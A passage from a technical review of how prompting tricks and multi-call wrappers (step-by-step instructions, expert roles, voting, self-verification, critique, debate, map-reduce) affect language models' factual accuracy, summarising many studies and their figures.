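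Adding the step-by-step instruction to the trained model raised the extracted-answer score by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, but lowered exact match by 1.5 and 3.1 points respectively. All four changes were significant. The instruction seems to have helped the model find answers but also made it phrase them less tersely, so a developer could report either a gain or a loss from the same replies, depending on the scoring rule.

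### Step-by-step requests on hard exam questions

Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania have tested popular prompting advice in a series called Prompting Science Reports. In one report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the 198 hard multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. The questions test more than recall, so the results bear on factual accuracy only indirectly. The study is still useful because the team asked every question 25 times under each prompt and could see how stable the answers were.

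One prompt was an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking. Another was "Think step by step." Among the five models not trained to think before answering, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not significant.

These gains are relative to a prompt that forbids reasoning, which few developers would use as their starting point. In a third condition, with no added instruction and no required answer format, most models wrote a short piece of reasoning anyway. A developer who adds "think step by step" to an ordinary prompt will therefore probably gain less than the reported figures.

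The request also made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that each model answered correctly in all 25 trials. The count rose by 20 questions (10.1 percentage points) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models, by as much as 34 questions (17.2 points) for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It fell even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest gain in average accuracy.

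The two results are compatible. For example, a model that answers directly might get one question right in all 25 trials and another in only 5. If reasoning changes these counts to 23 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the number of questions the model always gets right drops from one to zero. Average accuracy matters to a person who asks a question once, while a service that must give every customer the same correct answer has more reason to care about how many questions the model always gets right.

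The three models with trained thinking gained little or nothing. Scores rose 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in every trial also fell by 26. The request made these three models take 20–80% longer to reply, and the others 35–600% longer. Developers have since replaced all eight models, but the pattern agrees with Ma and Hewitt's later results.

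### Expert roles

Another common piece of advice is to give the model a role, such as a world-class expert in physics. Google recommends assigning roles in the guide for its Vertex AI platform, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published example prompts that do so. The hope is that words associated with expertise will steer the model towards text in which correct answers are more common.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), another Wharton report, tested role prompts on GPQA Diamond and on 300 MMLU-Pro questions about engineering, law and chemistry. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The roles included experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

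On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the role of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). This was one unexpected gain among dozens of comparisons, so chance or a quirk of that model is a better explanation than any general benefit of the role. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's.

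On MMLU-Pro, expert roles did not significantly help five of the six models, and the team found nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles. The engineering expert added 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no significant gain, so a developer who tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash would have wrongly concluded that expert roles work in general.

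Matching the expert to the subject did not help either. The team compared, for example, physics, mathematics and economics expert roles on physics questions, and none of these variations significantly beat the baseline on GPQA Diamond. When given mismatched roles, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. A lower score in that condition shows that the model followed the role literally, not that it lost knowledge.

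The baseline prompt in this study already gave the model a role, describing it as "a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". The comparison therefore measures what an expert role adds to a mildly flattering assistant role. Many commercial systems are set up in a similar way, but the comparison could miss a small benefit of an expert role over no role at all.

An earlier study avoids that problem. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend, with a prompt that contained only the question. It tested nine open-weight models on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. No role did significantly better than the question alone across the models, and some did worse. Roles from the question's own field did slightly better than other roles.

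Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy considerably. But when they tried to predict that role in advance, even with trained classifiers, they often did no better than choosing a role at random.

### Roles that lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that roles harm recall. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 roles in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150. In one comparison on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description. They suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recall, but this is a conjecture because they did not examine the models' internal workings.

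Their results for five small models appear below. The matched role is the one closest to the subject of the question.

| Model | No added role | Matched role | Average of all 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

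Every model lost accuracy, and an expert role matched to the subject did about as well as an arbitrary role.

The largest losses seem too big to be losses of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. For these questions, Hu and colleagues used the role of a "helpful assistant" in place of a social science expert. With the same role, Llama lost only six points on the group of miscellaneous subjects.

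The scoring method may be responsible. Hu and colleagues took the letter (A, B, C or D) that a model rated most probable as its next token, rather than having the model write an answer. If a role makes the model more likely to begin with a sentence, or shifts it towards one particular letter, this method can record a wrong answer even where the model would have written the right one. Part of Llama's loss also came from removing its default system prompt, the text that a chat model reads before the user's message. Removing that prompt without adding anything lowered its score by 4.4 points. The losses of one to three points for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B are a more plausible guide to the usual harm, at least for models of this size.

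### The case for role prompts

Many people use roles to control how an answer reads, and role prompts can help with that. Hu and colleagues tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks in which a grading model scores each reply from 1 to 10. Long role descriptions raised the score by 0.65 for extracting information from text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. When asked to draft an email, a model given a writer's role added a subject line and specific requests for feedback, and its score rose from 7 to 9.

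Even these benefits vary by model. Mistral-7B's writing score fell from 8.05 to 7.45 when it played a writer, though each category has only ten tasks. The effect on safety was more consistent. A "safety monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, and matched roles raised the average refusal rate for all three models that had not been trained to reason.

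Better presentation can raise a model's score without making its answers more accurate. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a structured format that the grading model scores higher, not to new facts. They also had Mistral-7B rate, one at a time, its own answers to mathematics questions written with and without a mathematician's role. It rated the answers written with the role higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench, where a separate model did the grading, the role lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. For example, when asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without the role. With the role, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

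Some studies do find gains in accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles either helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Because that range includes tasks with no significant difference, it makes roles look more helpful than they were. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when the role named a fairly specific field. With very narrow roles, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

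Giving a model one role for a whole task, such as an expert in biology, had no significant effect on average across the models. But a role written for each question did help, especially when it was specific. Gemma-2-27B generated these roles from the questions, with descriptions such as an expert in Minoan civilization.

This kind of role also names the topic, so it may prompt recall as related facts do. When the tested model had only two or three billion parameters, it also received a larger model's interpretation of the question, which the baseline lacked. Testing a prompt that names the topic without mentioning an expert would show how much the role itself contributes.

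Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. That figure is the lowest result among twelve names or six colours on a single task, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but the average loss was also significant. Since irrelevant details can change a score, a change after adding "expert" may have nothing to do with expertise. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) therefore uses paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control roles and treats differences among them as sensitivity to wording alone.

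Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain claimed for expert roles, up to 44 points, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined the roles with a step-by-step instruction in 20 models without trained thinking. The largest gain was on a set of five-option algebra questions, where Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2% to 67.3%.

The starting score was barely above guessing, although the same model solved about 85% of the word problems in GSM8K. The scoring code took the first text that looked like a valid answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. It may have missed the right letter in the baseline's replies, which would explain the low starting score better than an inability to do algebra. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the same model scored 34 points lower with the role prompt than in its plain baseline.

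Khan and colleagues' results on 1,000 TriviaQA questions are more relevant to factual recall, although they class the set as reading comprehension and the models may have had documents to read. Averaged over the 20 models, accuracy was 67.1% with the plain question, 68.8% with a step-by-step instruction and 69.6% with the best expert role added to that instruction. The role therefore added 0.8 points, but the team had tried several combinations of role and position in the prompt and picked the best one for each model. When each model named its own role in advance and the team chose only the position, the gain fell to 0.3 points.

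Roles did better without the step-by-step instruction. In a smaller test on six of the models, a role alone raised every model's TriviaQA accuracy, by an average of 2.0 points. These roles, too, had already done well on the same questions. The team ran no significance tests and warns against treating single-digit gains on small question sets as proof that the method is better.

Unsuitable roles had larger effects. As a comedian, GPT-4o mini scored 70.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 80.6% with its best expert role, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 70.7% to 50.6% as a politician. The Wharton team's toddler role also lowered accuracy. Roles can lower a model's accuracy more easily than they can raise it above the default, and for plain facts a fixed expert role seems to change accuracy by a point or two in either direction. Some models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, can react more strongly, so a developer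 who wants a role for its tone should check how it affects accuracy on the model in use.

### Warnings and requests for brevity

Prompts often include a warning such as "do not hallucinate". The warning adds no facts, cues or reasoning, so it seems unlikely to help a model recall a name it would otherwise miss, but it could make the model decline to answer more often. The measured effects of similar wording are on declining, and they come mostly from instructions that tell the model what to do instead of guessing.

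*AbstentionBench* (2025) used a system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and to ask for clarification when a question made no sense. With this prompt, models with and without trained thinking declined more of the questions they should have declined, with no significant drop in answers to the rest. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) ran a much smaller test of 50 questions. An instruction to abstain reduced the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to zero, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

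"Hallucination" there meant only answering a question that the model should have declined, so wrong answers to answerable questions did not affect the figure. The zero therefore does not show whether the instruction made the remaining answers more accurate.

Asking for a short answer can increase errors. The test set *Phare* (2025) varies the system prompt on factual questions in English, French and Spanish, with some versions asking for only a few words. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, such requests lowered resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. Resistance dropped considerably for Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini but changed little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The proposed explanation is that correcting a false claim takes more words than accepting it.

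That explanation applies best to questions with a mistaken premise. A plain question about who won an award can be answered in a few words, though a reply that short leaves a model not trained to think before answering no room to reason. Many test prompts ask for only the answer because short replies are easier to grade. If the baseline prompt includes that request and the wrapper omits it, some of the wrapper's gain may come from the omission rather than from the words its developer added.

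## Wrappers that check, vote or debate over several calls

Unlike wording added to a single call, a wrapper that makes several calls can average out random errors or look for mistakes in a draft. Like reasoning, extra calls help only with facts the model has stored, so the model must sometimes produce the correct answer or at least be able to recognize it.

### Voting over several answers

The simplest of these procedures is self-consistency. The wrapper sends the same question *N* times, with random sampling switched on so that the replies differ. It then extracts the final answer from each reply and returns the most frequent one:

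ŷ = arg max over *y* of Σᵢ 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*],

where *y*ᵢ is the answer from sample *i*, and 1[·] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. No step judges whether an answer is right. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the word problems in GSM8K.

Voting gives the right result only when the correct answer is the most common one, though it doesn't need a majority. For example, if an event took place in 1962 and a model answers 1962 in 40% of samples, voting returns the correct year only if every other year appears in fewer than 40% of samples.

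| Type of error | Five sampled answers | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1962, 1962, 1958, 1965, 1971 | 1962 (right) |
| Shared | 1962, 1962, 1958, 1958, 1958 | 1958 (wrong) |

If no two wrong answers ever match, a vote over five samples is right about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. If every wrong answer is 1958, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. With 25 samples, that figure falls to 15%. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that the share of correct samples does not determine how well voting works. An evaluator also needs to know which wrong answers agree.

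*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 samples with single answers and found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science questions in the test. Average accuracy can still rise, because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that it gets right half the time can gain up to 50. The researchers also looked for a low-compute way to predict which questions voting would help, but neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token worked.

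Factual questions are probably less suited to voting than mathematics. A slip at any step of a calculation can lead to many different totals, but a model that confuses two people with similar names tends to name the same wrong person every time. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), taking more samples raised the voting score from 70.9% to 73.1% on TriviaQA and from 86.3% to 89.6% on GSM8K. These gains are relative to a vote with fewer samples, not to a single answer.

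Different models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors lowered the vote's score, and so did giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

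*Odds Law* (2026) puts a number on the cost of shared errors. If the errors of *n* voters have correlation γ, the vote share is only as stable as that of

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Better models also leave less for voting to fix. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that the gain from voting shrinks as training improves a model's single answers, so the 18 points that PaLM gained are a poor guide to current models.

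### Checking a draft with separate questions

In Chain-of-Verification, the model looks for errors in its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
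4. It revises the draft to fit the new answers.

For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list left Clinton out.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the checking questions in one call that includes the draft, so it can easily repeat the draft's mistakes. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate call without the draft. They tested both on Llama 65B, a model without instruction training, and compared them with the same model answering in one call.

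| Task | Measure | One call | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | precision | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | precision | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Closed-book questions with several answers | F-score | 39 | 46 | 48 |
| Biographies | supported facts | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

An extra step that explicitly compared each checking answer with the draft raised the biography score to 71.4%.

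Much of the improvement came from removing material. On the lists of people, the best version cut wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying by the share of supported facts gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The closed-book questions are the best evidence that checking can also add correct answers. Precision rose from 40% to 50%, and the model found 46% of the reference answers, up from 38%.

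Checking worked on lists because the checking questions were easier than the original one. About 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. To list politicians born in a given city, the model has to search through many people, but to answer a checking question it only has to recall one fact about a named person. Calderon and colleagues also found, using reversed questions, that a model may recall a fact in one direction and not the other.

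Checking a draft is less useful when the question has a single short answer than when it asks for a list. If the draft names the wrong winner of an award, the obvious checking question is the original question again, and the model will probably repeat its mistake. Asking which award that person won might expose the error, but the model would then have to find the right name or decline to answer, whereas with a list it only has to delete the wrong entry.

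The form of the checking question also matters. On the Wikipedia categories, factored checking reached 22% precision with open questions but 19% with yes-or-no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

### Critique and revision

In self-critique, a looser form of checking, the model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in its prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier studies that reported large gains had used the reference answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table shows scores with and without that help. HotpotQA questions, which the team used closed-book, require combining several facts.

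| Model | Question set | First answer | After two reviews | After up to two reviews, stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

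Every score fell without the reference answers. The HotpotQA test had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop of six questions there could be due to chance.

Stopping retries once the answer is correct can raise accuracy even if the model cannot find errors. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% after two retries, close to the 89.7% the model reached.

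*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) has useful names for the two effects of a revision. A rescue turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the first answers have accuracy *a*, and revision rescues a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

When a model's first answers are 80% accurate, revising them raises accuracy only if the model is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, the ratio must exceed 21. The required ratio is lower on hard factual questions, where most first answers are wrong, but there the model often lacks the fact it needs to correct them.

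Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, when reviewing its own answers on GSM8K, was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. They conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning. The review prompt can also push a model to change its answer. Asking Llama 2 to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" lowered its GSM8K score from 62.0% to 58.0% after one review, while asking it to report any serious problems lowered the score to 43.5%.

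A weak first prompt can make revision look useful. One published gain, from 44.0% to 67.0%, came from a task in which the model writes text containing a given list of concepts. The review prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

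A model's verdicts on its own answers can also be used to weight a vote. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) weighted each sampled answer by the probability of the verdict "correct" divided by that of "incorrect". In the example with the shared error, two votes for 1962, each with a weight of 2, would beat three votes for 1958, each with a weight of 1. The weighting fails if the model finds 1958 just as convincing when it checks as when it answers. The researchers found that self-checking worked well in most settings, though its value depended on how they used the scores. They tested only mathematics and one small model.

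In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used training instead of a wrapper to make models check their answers. The models learned to answer a question, answer a checking question, answer the original question again, and decline if the two answers conflicted. On TriviaQA, this cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions. Correct answers also fell, from 77.0% to 74.7%, so the drop in wrong answers came from declining to answer more questions.

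The team then tested whether a disturbance in the prompt could replace the training. They put a random question and its answer before the real question and altered the chat format so that the model continued from earlier text. To see how many correct answers were lost, they measured recall, defined here as the number of correct answers divided by that number plus the number of questions that the original model got right but the altered one declined. For Gemma-2-9B, recall was 76.9% with the disturbance and 94.3% with trained checking. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, recall was 56.4% with the disturbance and 91.2% with training, but precision when answering was higher with the disturbance, at 94.3% compared with 73.9%.

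The experiment by Altinisik and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that models must learn this kind of checking in training, because an unrelated question distracts a model rather than making it check its answer. In the same study, a wrapper that took several samples and declined to answer when they disagreed gave Gemma-2-9B the same recall as training, 94.3%, with only slightly lower precision. But it did badly on some smaller models, including Qwen2.5-3B, which had a recall of 26.8% and often failed to judge whether its own samples agreed.

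### Debate and comparisons at equal cost

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question and give their reasons. The wrapper shows every copy all the answers, each copy writes a revised answer, and the process repeats for a few rounds. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) credits the first such tests to Du and colleagues, who reported better results than with self-correction.

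In a debate on a factual question, a copy of the model that recalls a relevant detail could share it and help the others remember more. But the copies share the same weights and so the same misconceptions, and a copy with the right answer may abandon it to join a wrong majority. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) tested debate on questions that most copies of Qwen3-8B initially got wrong. On the economics questions, all three debate methods scored below 10%. Discussion rarely corrected a shared error, though low scores are expected on questions chosen this way.

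When three copies of a model debate for three rounds, they make nine calls. Comparing the result with a single answer mixes the effect of the debate with the effect of having more attempts. A budget-matched comparison gives the baseline the same resources, usually as independent samples with a vote. A wrapper that makes nine calls must beat a vote over nine plain samples to show that its procedure adds anything beyond the extra attempts.

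Huang and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set. They used the prompts from Du and colleagues, who had tested only 100 questions.

| Responses per question | Independent samples with a vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate gained about six points over a single answer, but the vote gained 11.5 with the same nine responses.

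Tests on newer models mostly give the same result. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate with 23 models. Debate scored higher than a single answer, by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 5.7 on CommonsenseQA and 6.6 on MMLU, but it had no advantage over a vote across nine independent samples. In another test, with mixed teams of models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat through five rounds.

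To isolate the effect of discussion, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with a control in which copies revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. The control gained as much over a single answer as debate did, and on a hard subset of MMLU it matched or beat debate for all three models. So revision does not always lower accuracy, although it did for Huang and colleagues.

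Debate narrowly beats voting in some tests. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found it slightly better on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a workshop study in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points at equal running time, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty. In that study, no procedure using an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single step-by-step answer from the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

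The result depends on how the budget is measured. Each round of debate adds to the transcript that every copy of the model must read, so nine debate calls use more tokens than nine independent samples. Matching the number of calls therefore favors debate, and matching tokens or running time is a stricter test. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also cites a study that capped reasoning tokens and found that a single call did as well as or better than five multi-agent designs on multi-step questions, except when the supplied text was heavily corrupted.

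*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reported a larger gain when several different models judged a fixed set of 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. The judges' consensus picked better answers than a vote among the 12 did on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. But the judging required calls beyond the 12 samples, and the other models bring knowledge that Qwen3-235B may lack. This result supports combining models more than wrapping a single one.

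*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites several studies in which wrappers found through automatic search did no better than plain sampling or other simple baselines. When one of these studies matched token budgets and removed ways of exploiting the scorer, most of the advantage over independent samples disappeared.

Most of these comparisons use mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how well models recall names or dates. The original Chain-of-Verification study compared the method only with single answers, so it lacks a fair baseline. For lists and biographies, a fair baseline would require drafting the text several times and keeping the statements that recur, because whole texts rarely match closely enough for a vote.

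### How a wrapper can lose part of the question

A wrapper that makes several calls also sets what text each call receives, and a mistake there can lower accuracy by more than voting or checking usually raises it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this in six models from early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The main experiment compared direct answers with answers from three wrappers on four sets of safety questions, with 60,112 scored responses in total.

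In the ReAct wrapper, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator, but had no web search. In the critic wrapper, a second call reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the model could revise once. In the map-reduce wrapper, the model split the task into smaller questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

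On the full multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, one of the question sets, accuracy averaged over the models was 83.5% for direct answers, 84.4% with ReAct, 87.6% with the critic and 64.2% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered accuracy by 37.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 24.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.9 for GPT-5.2.

The main identifiable cause was missing answer options. When the model split a multiple-choice question into smaller ones, it usually left out the options, so the workers answered open-ended questions. The final call then had to turn their replies into one of the original choices. Gringras inspected the text sent to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the prompts asking the model to split the task, but in at most five of the prompts at any worker position.

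To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every worker prompt for 100 *TruthfulQA* questions and 100 from BBQ, a test of social bias. Claude Opus 4.6 got 189 of the 200 right directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 Maverick, which had lost 15 questions, recovered none. Missing options therefore explain much of the fall for some models, but not all of it. The added text also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not come from the options alone.

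Longer reasoning did not cause the drop in accuracy with map-reduce. On a mixed set of 200 questions, map-reduce lowered the accuracy of five models by 5.5 to 30 points, while a step-by-step prompt that kept the answer options changed it by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. In another experiment, three workers each received the complete question and a fourth call combined their answers. This four-call wrapper gave 772 acceptable multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as answering directly with one call.

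The critic's improvement on *TruthfulQA* may come from what the model is told to look for. A second experiment varied the instructions but kept the number of calls at four, using 300 questions per benchmark in each condition. Strong warnings about misconceptions raised all six models' *TruthfulQA* scores over direct answers, from 69.0% to 87.7% for Llama 4 Maverick but only from 98.3% to 98.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Strong warnings about bias lowered all six models' BBQ scores, by 22 points for Mistral Large 2, partly because models more often replied that the answer was unknown when the passage gave it. Warnings about misconceptions suit *TruthfulQA* because it tests for them, but there is little reason to expect them to help a model recall who won an award.

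Gringras also included a control of 500 two-option questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. No wrapper significantly lowered any model's accuracy on these questions. Under map-reduce, average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way. The only significant change was a gain for Claude Opus 4.6, from 49.2%, which is no better than guessing, to 60.0%. Removing the options from a yes-or-no question also takes away little information, so accuracy may have stayed steady because of the question format and not because factual recall is robust.

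## Gains that come from answering fewer or more questions

Besides switching answers between right and wrong, a wrapper can make a model decline questions it used to answer, or answer questions it used to decline. Either change affects the scores, even if the model recalls the same facts.

Accuracy is the product of two quantities:

accuracy = share of questions answered × precision when answering.

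The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong (one minus the precision). A wrapper that makes a model decline more often can therefore reduce wrong answers without adding correct ones.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions, first alone and then with a wrapper:

| | Model alone | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
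| Right | 400 | 380 |
| Wrong | 400 | 220 |
| Declined | 200 | 400 |
| Share answered | 80% | 60% |
| Precision when answering | 50% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 38% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 22% |
| Score with no penalty | 400 | 380 |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | 0 | 160 |

The developer could truthfully advertise 45% fewer hallucinations, although the model now gives 20 fewer correct answers. Without a penalty for errors, the wrapper lowers the score by 20 points. With a penalty of one point per error, it raises the score by 160. The two versions tie at a penalty of one ninth of a point, so the wrapper is better for anyone who would set a larger penalty.

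The wrapper in this example is useful because it identifies likely wrong answers much better than chance, though this is a different ability from recalling more facts. Declining 200 of the 800 answered questions at random would have removed about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, leaving precision at about 50%. Assuming the wrapper changed no other answers, it instead removed 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones.

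The same arithmetic works in reverse. In the opening example, the model declined fewer questions, and its accuracy rose while its precision fell.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Developers who want better answers often let a reasoning model think for longer. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models, using 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions combine several facts. In one, the model must identify the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died.

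The researchers lengthened the reasoning in three ways, depending on what each model allowed. For some models, they raised an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. For others, they raised the budget of thinking tokens. For the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Qwen3, they added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning, up to 12 times.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning got longer. When o4-mini's reasoning became more than eight times as long, its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its reasoning nearly tripled. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over six points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the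 smallest budget had cut their reasoning short. Doubling the budget from there added nothing on SimpleQA.

Wrong answers changed much more than accuracy did, as these results on SimpleQA show:

| Model | Change in hallucination rate with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
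| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% throughout, so a leaderboard that ranks models by F-score would have missed the extra errors.

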